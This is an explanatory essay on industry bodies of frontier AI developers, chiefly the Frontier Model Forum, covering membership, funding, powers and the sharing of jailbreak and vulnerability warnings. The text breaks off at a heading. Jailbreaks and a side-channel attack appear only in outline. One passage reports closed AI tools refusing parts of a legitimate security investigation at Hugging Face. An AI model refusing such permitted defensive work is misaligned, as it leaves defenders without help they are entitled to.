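# What a shared industry body of frontier AI developers does, and what makes it effective

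## What an industry body of AI developers is and which ones exist

An industry body of artificial intelligence (AI) developers is a standing organisation that competing companies fund and govern to do work that none of them does well alone. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. Competitors have reasons to worry about one another's mistakes, and those reasons explain most of what such a body does.

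The natural members of an industry body are frontier developers, the firms that build frontier AI models. These are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary performance benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. A developer some months behind the leader can therefore still qualify. The Forum chose this wide definition to bring in more firms that could contribute. At its launch, it had defined frontier models more narrowly, as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models (Anthropic, 2023). Read literally, that definition excluded every model already on the market.

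Legislators have preferred to set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives this threshold as 10²⁵ in European Union law and 10²⁶ in the laws of California and New York. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the European threshold but not the two American ones. A fixed threshold is easier to check than a ranking, but it has to be amended to keep up with the frontier.

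### Why rivals cooperate on safety

A flaw found in one developer's product often affects several others. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which extracts information from the by-products of a system's operation instead of breaking into it. The research team that found the attack notified 28 providers of language models in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several had still not answered by November, when the team published the paper after a delay to give willing firms time. The researchers had to organise the disclosure themselves, with some help from Microsoft's security staff. A standing body can set up a channel for such warnings before anyone needs it. The case also suggests that a small body has limits, since the team notified 28 providers and the Forum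 has only six members, which do not include xAI or Mistral.

An accident at one company can hurt the rest of its industry. The whole American nuclear industry lost public trust after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could likewise ruin the business for everyone and bring on a new "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up. Firms that prevent such an accident protect their own profits as well as the public. This claim rests on the nuclear comparison, and nobody can yet test it on AI itself. It also supports options other than an organisation like the Forum. The paper discusses compulsory insurance, with the insurer acting as the industry's central self-regulator.

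Firms that share an interest may still not act on it, because each gains by letting others bear the cost, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a good test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $6 million to develop and is worth $2 million to each of six developers. No firm will build it alone, since it would lose $4 million. If all six split the bill, each pays $1 million and comes out $1 million ahead. But a firm that stays out while the other five pay comes out $2 million ahead, and if every firm reasons this way, nobody builds the test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the general result as systematic underinvestment in safety, which persists even when all parties agree they would benefit from investing, partly because they cannot make believable promises to one another. Membership fees solve part of this problem, but outsiders can still read whatever the body publishes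 without paying.

The pace of AI development is a harder problem than shared research costs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition may push developers to advance models faster than safeguards, and proposes joint safety research as one way to avoid this. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slowing capability development until safety work catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to.

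The paper uses a mathematical model of two firms. A safety threshold, which represents something like the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate slower than the firms' top development speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. As the leader moves further past the threshold, the risk never falls, but each further step adds no more risk than the one before. A firm already far past the threshold therefore adds comparatively little risk by continuing. Racing is an equilibrium in this model, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone. This holds even when the threshold's rate of increase is arbitrarily close to the firms' top speed, so that staying safe would require hardly any slowing. The obstacle is what each firm expects the other to do. An industry body would have to change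 those expectations, and meetings and published advice may not be enough.

Members also have a more plainly commercial motive to cooperate. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three firms were exchanging information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another firm's model at scale and in breach of that firm's terms of service. American officials estimate that this loses US developers billions of dollars a year, according to a person familiar with the estimate. The practice also raises safety concerns, because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Rivals probably cooperate readily here because doing so serves both safety and revenue, so this example is weak evidence that they would cooperate where the two conflict.

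Other pressures discourage openness. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if firms fear it will expose them to regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

### Four kinds of organisation, and pledges

People use "industry body" for organisations that do quite different jobs. It helps to distinguish them by whom they address and what happens to a member that ignores them.

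A trade association speaks for its members to lawmakers and usually lobbies for rules that suit them. Some observers saw the Forum as one from the start. At the launch, Confino described it in Fortune (*Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be…*) as a trade organisation that might use its members' expertise to gain undue influence over policy. He quoted Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, who holds that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, although its US tax status as a business league would permit it. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. In the same testimony, he advised policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels instead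 of creating new ones, and said that industry needed clear guidance on what antitrust law allows firms to share. This advice is lobbying by Fagan's broad definition, but not by a narrower one that covers only campaigning for or against a particular bill.

In a technical forum, specialists from member firms compare methods, fund studies and publish what they can agree on. A member that ignores the advice risks little more than disapproval from other members. This description best fits the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and third-party assessments.

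Standards organisations write precise specifications by a set procedure, so that different firms' products work together or their test results become comparable. A standard binds nobody until a customer writes it into a contract or a government writes it into law. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) is a recent example. It promotes open standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It launched in December 2025 and had 305 members by October 2026, among them Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. Its main concern is interoperability, which is as useful to a bank as to a developer. The Forum is less directly involved in setting standards. Its mandate is to support their development, and in September 2025, for instance, it commented on an outline for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

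The strongest form of industry body is the self-regulatory organisation, which writes rules for its members, checks whether they comply and punishes those that do not, sometimes under a government regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American brokerage firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are using FINRA as the model for a new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without such powers, it would be a standards organisation rather than a self-regulatory organisation.

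Unlike an industry body, a pledge convened by a government has signatories but no standing organisation, so it has no staff, no budget and nobody responsible for following up. In July 2023, the month the Forum launched, the White House announced a voluntary agreement on AI safeguards with the Forum's four founders plus Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed another pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks developers for internal controls and outside audits, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors.

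According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories came from four Forum members (Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) and two companies outside the Forum, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. The Forum's other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord could grow into something more permanent if they do.

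### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Large technology companies founded an earlier body than the Forum, the Partnership on AI, in 2016. Its members include universities and civil-society groups as well as companies. It deals with the effects of AI on society in general, a much wider subject than the dangers of the most advanced models. When the four founders launched the Forum, they named the Partnership and MLCommons, which also has a mixed membership, among the efforts they hoped to support.

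In a body with broad membership, civil-society members can raise objections that no developer has a reason to raise, but a company will hesitate to describe an unfixed weakness in its model to such a large and varied audience. The Forum's founders settled for a small group of developers and promised to consult the others.

The founders announced the Forum on July 26, 2023, with four purposes: to advance safety research, identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and support applications of AI to problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. The Forum's mission statement no longer includes the last of these. Its three remaining mandates are best practices and support for standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. The Forum now concentrates on large risks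 to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. This narrower focus makes sense because competitors have more to gain from working together against weapons misuse than from jointly supporting beneficial applications.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced an executive director in October 2023, and an associated research fund, the AI Safety Fund, opened its first round of grants in April 2024. Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024. The Forum said both had to show a record of building safety measures into their development work. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, meaning model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Meserole told Congress that by June 2026 the Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to security research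 and evaluations.

The Forum's only members at that point were still Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it has announced no others since. In May 2026 it said it was working to extend its information sharing to other frontier companies, but it didn't name any.

The main bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Founded | Members | Purpose | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
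| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, universities and civil-society groups | Responsible use of AI in general | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety and security of frontier models | No; it publishes guidance, and members share information voluntarily |
| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | 305 organisations (October 2026) | Open standards for AI agents | No; firms choose whether to adopt its standards |
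| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors | Undecided; the planners have not set out its powers |

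## Choosing the body's powers and its members

The founders of an industry body have to decide what it may require of its members and which firms may join. Each choice limits the other. A firm may send staff to a workshop with forty rivals, but it will tell very few of them about a flaw it has not fixed. And a body with the power to fine careless firms achieves little with it if those firms never join.

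### A ladder of powers

The body's possible powers range from arranging meetings to punishing members. The stronger its powers, the more control members give up over their own conduct.

| Power | What members have to accept | The Frontier Model Forum's position |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Their specialists spend time with rivals' specialists | Holds workshops and expert working groups |
| Share information | Rivals learn about their weaknesses, under rules on who may see and use the information | Has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025 |
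| Publish guidance | They agree on a common text, and look bad if they ignore it | Publishes issue briefs and technical reports |
| Set standards | Precise requirements, which their own products might fail | Supports other organisations' standards work |
| Audit | Outsiders inspect their models, records and procedures | Publishes advice on outside assessments but does not audit |
| Punish | Investigations, then fines, suspension or expulsion | Has announced no such power |

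In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* presents the brief as an emerging consensus in the industry. This guidance is still far from a standard that a developer could fail. To turn it into a standard, members would have to agree on a particular test, a score that counts as dangerous and the safeguards that must follow.

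The ladder ranks powers by how tightly they bind members, not by how much trust they need. Sharing information ranks low because a member can keep quiet without penalty, yet it needs a great deal of trust. The Agentic AI Foundation can write standards with hundreds of members because none has to reveal a secret to the others. A body can therefore skip steps, and its founders would do better to pick the powers that suit the job than to work up from the bottom.

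If the body's staff both help a company solve problems and audit it, the company may tell them less. Penalties are limited because members of a voluntary body can resign. A firm that values its membership at $2 million will leave rather than pay a $5 million fine. Heavy penalties work only if leaving would cost the firm more, for instance because customers, insurers or governments require membership. SAFA may face this problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it without government oversight and have not yet decided who else may join, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

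Rivals will agree to a body with modest powers, but it may never acquire stronger ones, because member firms would have to vote to let it inspect them. The Forum has moved slowly even where its founders wanted to act. They gave it an information-sharing role at launch, but its members took another 20 months to sign an agreement.

### The Forum's governance and finances

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar associations. According to ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*, a page on one such technology trade group, these associations exist to improve business conditions, and donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax. Unlike a charity, which has to serve the public, a business league may serve its own industry. The Forum's focus on public safety therefore comes from its three mandates, not its tax status,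 and its members could presumably change those mandates.

The member companies oversee the Forum and its executive director through an operating board of their own representatives. The annual report lists six board members, one from each company. Judging by their titles, four of the six work mainly on policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director from its cloud business. The Forum has a single class of voting members, according to the tax filing data that Siviq republishes, so Amazon and Meta are in the same voting class as the four founders.

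This arrangement suits a body that convenes and advises, because the people on the board can commit their companies to taking part. It would work badly for an auditor, because whenever the board heard a case against a member company, one board member would be judging their own employer and the other five would be judging a competitor.

Member fees fund the Forum. It reported operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, which comes to $500,000 per member in 2025 if all six paid the same. The annual report gives spending only as percentages. Programmes took 55% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, administration 42% and 35%, and development 3% and 4%. According to the tax data, the Forum spent $1,026,420 in 2024, about half of that year's income, which left net assets of $974,676. If the percentages apply to that total, it spent about $565,000 on programmes in 2024.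 The annual report has no total for 2025, but 61% of that year's income would be about $1.8 million.

These are small sums for an organisation funded by six of the world's largest AI developers. The Association for Competitive Technology took in $15.5 million in 2024, nearly eight times the Forum's income. The AI Safety Fund, at $12 million, is also bigger than the Forum's budget. The fund's money came from the Forum's four founders and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. The Forum took over running the fund after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

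With an income of $3 million, the Forum can run workshops, commission a few studies and write reports, but it could hardly afford to keep inspectors in six companies. If the members wanted it to audit them, they would have to pay much higher fees and change its rules.

### The Forum's entry tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three conditions for joining, which concern a firm's capability, its safety record and its willingness to contribute.

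To meet the capability requirement, a firm must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The requirement was stricter in July 2023, when the founders opened membership to organisations that develop *and* deploy such models, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of their announcement. Under the present wording, a cloud company that only ran other developers' frontier models for many customers could arguably qualify.

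To establish its safety record, a firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that a review may lead it to delay or suspend deployment. This last requirement is probably the most demanding, because it rules out reviews that can never stop a launch, but the firm does not have to show that a review has ever stopped one.

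Finally, a member must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years. This commitment makes the budget more predictable and discourages a firm from joining for a few months to learn what its rivals know.

All of these are conditions for entry. The membership page doesn't mention any review after joining, so a member that later weakened its safety process could apparently stay.

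### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the capability test

The Forum's definition of a frontier model is wide enough to include models from companies that nobody expects to attend its meetings. One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing-based developer Moonshot. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, 2026, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, using the Progress Index, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis tracks model capability over time. On December 3, 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi's score was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier, around September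 1.

Under the Forum's 12-month rule, Kimi had to outperform only the models in wide use by December 3, 2025. No publicly available closed model reached 337 until September 2026, and no open-weight model scored higher than Kimi. All the year-old models must therefore score lower, so Kimi qualifies by a margin of about nine months. It would stop qualifying around September 1, 2027, when Claude Fable 5.1 will have been on the market for a year. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but the Forum counts only models in wide use.

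A single index could mislead, and some evidence suggests that public benchmarks make open-weight models look better than they are. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its separate Intelligence Index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. This may be partly because developers cannot easily train a model to do well on questions they have never seen, but the new version also replaced several tests.

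The definition allows a lag of twelve months, which leaves a lot of room for such errors. On an index by the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, argued that Kimi's predecessor did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

Moonshot is probably not the only Chinese developer that would pass. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed at the level of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

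As development speeds up, the 12-month limit also lets the definition include models that are further behind the leader in capability, because models improve more in a year. The Forum could correct for this by shortening the period, but it would then lose some of the wider group of firms that it wrote the definition to attract.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and the capability test evidently does not explain why. The membership page sets no condition about nationality. It lists members but not applicants, so it doesn't show whether Moonshot was turned down or never applied. The condition on safety reviews might be harder for open-weight developers in general to meet, because they can delay a release but can't suspend a model once people have downloaded the weights.

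A more likely obstacle is that members use the Forum against some of these companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that members share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, and that Anthropic has named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among those responsible. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, Hindustan Times reported. Members could hardly discuss how to catch these companies if the companies' own representatives were present.

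That is a good reason to keep them out of one activity, but a weaker reason to keep them out of all the others. A working group on tests for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, could include Moonshot's specialists without showing them how Anthropic detects distillation. The Forum would have to keep the two activities separate, and American members might still worry about helping a competitor or about how their own government would react.

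### Small clubs and broad bodies

The main advantage of a small club is secrecy. If each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking a shared secret, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 6% with six members (1 − 0.99⁶) and about 70% with 120. The 1% is an invented figure, but the risk of a leak will rise with membership in any body where everyone sees everything.

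A small club can also act faster. Six companies' security teams can join a call the day someone finds a new way around a model's safeguards, while a body with hundreds of members has to work through committees. Members with similar businesses can also agree on more. A bank and an AI developer can support a common standard for AI agents, but they have much less to discuss about when a developer should hold back a model.

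But a small membership leaves gaps, and the Forum's are large. All six members are American. The non-members include Mistral, the leading French developer; xAI, which makes the Grok models and now operates as SpaceXAI; and Nvidia, which makes chips and also publishes its own models. Both xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House accord, so they do not object to joint commitments as such. It is less clear whether the best models from Mistral and Nvidia would pass the Forum's capability test than whether Kimi would.

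The Forum does not exclude open-weight developers on principle. Amazon, a member, released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, making it the leading American open-weight model. Two days later, Raschka found that Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so it also passes the capability test. But the strongest open-weight model comes from Moonshot, which is not a member, and Ergo is about three months behind it.

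A small group of leading firms also attracts suspicion. Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the Forum, has already raised the charge of a "cartel".

Founders can soften the trade-off by giving different people access to different information. In March 2025 the Forum proposed that developers publish some results of biological safety tests, share others only within trusted networks of experts, and keep the rest private. Membership could work the same way, with a small core that exchanges sensitive warnings and a wider circle that helps write guidance. Alternatively, every member could report to a central team, which would remove the details and pass on the lessons. The risk of a leak would then depend mostly on that team rather than on the number of members.

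### When safety depends on the least careful developer

Whether the gaps in membership matter depends on the type of work. Some of an industry body's work benefits everyone once one group does it well, so it makes little difference how many developers belong to the body that funds it. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test uses 322 questions to measure whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. The non-profit SecureBio developed it with support from the AI Safety Fund, and safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use it.

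How well safeguards on released models protect the public depends mostly on the weakest ones, because an attacker who can get help from one developer's model does not need to get past the safeguards on any other.

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what this means for a small club. Suppose six of nine developers are members. Each member has a 1% chance per year of releasing a model that leads to a disaster, and each of the three outsiders has a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (0.99⁶ × 0.95³), or about 19%. If the club halved its members' risk, the total would fall only to about 17%. If the outsiders instead matched the members' original 1% risk, it would fall to about 9%. The result holds as long as most of the risk comes from outside the club.

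The best objection to this argument is that most of the risk may come from the companies with the most capable models. They reach each new danger first, and their models may do more damage if something goes wrong. If the objection is right, a body limited to these companies covers most of the risk, and adding a dozen weaker developers would mainly slow it down.

Both views can be right about the same danger at different times. A dangerous ability will usually appear first in a leading closed model, where the members' safeguards apply, and later in an outsider's model. The safeguards therefore delay the danger, by around three to seven months on current estimates. The delay is valuable if people use it, for example to repair vulnerable software or prepare a defence against a biological threat. A body that prevents misuse of its members' models but does nothing with the delay achieves much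 less than it appears to.

The delay ends more abruptly when a model's weights are open, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Z.ai is not a member of the Forum.

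Gaps in membership matter more as a body's powers increase. Guidance that members can ignore puts them at little disadvantage, but an expensive compulsory safeguard might put them at a larger one if customers can switch to a developer that does without it. NDTV reports that many Chinese models are much cheaper than American ones and that businesses are turning to them to save money. If a body of six firms imposed heavy requirements on its members, they could therefore lose business to the developers the body most needs to influence. This is a reason to recruit widely before adding audits and penalties, or to wait until governments impose similar requirements on outsiders.

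### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Several of the companies missing from the Forum have since joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and a group of partners announced on July 27, 2026. The alliance develops and shares open tools for protecting software and AI agents. It aims to find, repair and disclose vulnerabilities using technology that anyone can inspect. By August 4 it had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. They include cloud providers, banks, security companies and software foundations as well as AI developers.

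The Alliance began with an argument about policy. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets, and warns that blanket restrictions on them would concentrate power in a few closed providers. It accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry risks too, and that defenders need systems they can study, adapt and run on their own machines. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it sells chips to companies that run open models.

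Its main example is a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed AI tools refused to carry out parts of the investigation because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This supports the claim that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and the Firefox result is evidence for the other side. GLM 5.2 also came from Z.ai, which, like Moonshot and DeepSeek, is not on the Alliance's list of partners.

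The two bodies overlap as follows.

| Developers | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft | Member | Member |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Member | Not listed |
| Cohere, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI (as SpaceXAI) | Not a member | Member |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai | Not a member | Not listed |

The Alliance is a rival to the Forum in two ways. It makes the case for open models to governments, while three of the Forum's founders, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sell access to closed ones. It has also begun work on sharing information about incidents, one of the Forum's three mandates. On August 4 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published an Alliance working group's draft guidelines, called Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participants would report incidents and near misses in confidence. Others would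 analyse the reports, inform the people affected, look for safety controls that fail repeatedly and publish recommendations. If both bodies go ahead separately, a company with a problem to report may have to choose between them, and neither will see the full pattern of failures.

Otherwise, they do different jobs. The Alliance concentrates on cybersecurity, and much of its work concerns the software around a model, such as identity checks, permissions and logs. The Forum also deals with biological and other weapons risks and with the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes the Alliance's purpose as making open models and the tools around them safer to build and use. The announcement sets no capability or safety-record requirements for joining. That helps explain how the Alliance recruited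 so many organisations so quickly, but it also means that membership is little evidence of how careful a firm is.

Amazon and Microsoft are the only companies in both bodies, so they could connect the two. They would have to keep what they learn in the Forum confidential, so they could not simply forward its warnings to more than 120 organisations. They could share tools more easily. Microsoft, for instance, has published software that turns past incidents and the results of simulated attacks into tests that developers can repeat whenever they change a system. Such a test can protect developers outside the Forum without revealing which company first had the problem.

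## Pooling information about threats and vulnerabilities

When one developer finds a flaw that may also affect its rivals' models, an industry body can warn them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a formal agreement to share such warnings since March 2025. Banks have run a similar channel for warnings about computer crime since 1999, and their experience suggests that setting up a channel is easier than getting firms to report their own problems through it.

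### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" because a system built for one purpose may work badly for another. People often use the three terms interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn together and prevent harm | To let an authority oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |
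| Timing | Continuous, usually before any harm | After an incident, by a deadline | Immediately, once someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |

Suppose a tester discovers a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards, before anyone has misused it. Telling other developers about it is information sharing. If an attacker later uses the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the law may require the affected company to notify a government authority, which is incident reporting. The company's engineers and lawyers also try to block the jailbreak, find out what the attacker obtained and limit the damage. This work is called incident response, and most of it happens inside the company.

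The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting matters most for near misses, because companies would tell their rivals less about them if doing so automatically created a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum therefore wants voluntary channels to handle near misses and false alarms, and mandatory reports to cover only incidents above a clear threshold. It also warns that a short deadline can force a company to report before it knows the cause, and that an authority may receive reports without having the staff to act on them.

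Forum members stand to gain from this argument, since a narrow definition of an incident means fewer reports for them to file. The point about near misses is still a good one, but it assumes that companies will share them voluntarily. If a company doesn't, nobody outside it will hear of its near misses under a narrow reporting rule.

### From a finding to a repair

A hypothetical case shows what a sharing channel has to do. A tester at company A finds a jailbreak that gets past the company's safeguards on questions about dangerous viruses, and suspects it also works on other companies' models.

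Company A first has to check that the agreement covers the finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 28, 2025) lists three categories. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, so this category includes information about likely attackers and signs of an attack. Capabilities of concern include help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act on its own. The jailbreak is a vulnerability. If A's tests also showed that the model gives better help with viruses than any earlier model, that would be a capability of concern.

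On its own, the first category could cover almost any fault, because it includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality". The Forum narrows it by limiting the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety. It argues that a narrow scope brings together the specialists who can fix a problem, while a vague one produces more messages than anyone has time to read. Meserole (2026) made the same case to Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asking that channels for frontier risks favour useful information over volume. The disadvantage is that somebody has to decide in advance which problems are serious, and a new kind of danger may not look serious at first.

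Next, company A needs to know who will see the warning. So far, only Forum members take part, though the Forum plans a pilot with other frontier developers. Access within each company matters just as much, because the people who maintain B's safeguards need the details of the jailbreak, while B's sales staff could use them only to win customers from A. The financial sector's centre marks information with one of four colours (white, green, yellow or red) to control how widely it is shared. An AI body could similarly have one level for the named specialists who will test the flaw and another for a summary that managers may read.

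Before sending the warning, A should remove details its rivals could use commercially, such as how it built the model, its customers' names and its release plans. But the warning should still include enough detail for B's engineers to reproduce the problem, A's assessment of how serious it is, and any repair that worked. A message saying only that "a jailbreak affects biological safeguards" wouldn't help them. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that protect intellectual property and keep exchanges within antitrust law, but it hasn't described how they work.

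The warning then has to reach the right person quickly. The Forum practised this before the agreement existed, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. In each case, the Forum helped notify researchers doing the same work at other member companies. These trials tested whether the Forum could reach the right people, but not whether companies would share secrets, because the information was already public or about to be. A shared urgency scale would help recipients decide what to read first, and the Forum released a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

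When B receives the warning, it tests its own model and repairs it if necessary. The agreement allows recipients to use shared information for nine safety and security purposes, including strengthening safeguards, designing evaluations, preparing for incidents and looking for weaknesses in their own systems. B may train its model to resist the jailbreak, but it may not use the finding in an advertisement about A's poor security. This rule is hard to enforce because engineers can't forget what they have read about a rival's model when they return to ordinary development.

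Finally, B should tell A and the Forum whether the jailbreak worked on its model, how it responded and how long that took. Otherwise A won't know whether its warning helped, and the Forum won't know which members never act on warnings. When researchers disclosed the Whisper Leak attack, some providers never replied, so the researchers couldn't tell whether warning them had helped. The Forum hasn't published its agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether recipients have any duty to reply.

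### The channel's first year

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, gives the fullest public account of what members have exchanged. It lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The collections are probably the most useful, because a developer can test its own model against all the jailbreaks a rival has collected, and repeat the test before each release.

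Members have also used the channel to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a doctor or from someone planning an attack. The Forum says this work has produced documents on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for testing the models. It plans to use the channel to distribute other safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

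The update doesn't say how many findings members exchanged, how many of the six contributed, how long warnings took to arrive or how long recipients took to fix anything. It mentions no failures, such as warnings that came too late or that recipients ignored. Its description would fit six companies exchanging hundreds of findings, or two companies sending most of the material while the other four read it. In May the Frontier Model Forum added that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no example.

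In May, the Frontier Model Forum promised to share more lessons over the coming months, but by September it had listed no further update on the channel among its publications. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, asked for members to use the channel heavily and for the public to learn how much they use it.

Secrecy is partly justified. With only six members, if the body reported that one of them took three months to fix a flaw, people would try to guess which one, and members might respond by sharing less. But publishing the total number of warnings and the median time to fix a flaw would not identify any member. Without such figures, the public evidence shows that the channel exists and that members have used it, but not that it has made their models much safer.

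### How much pooling can add

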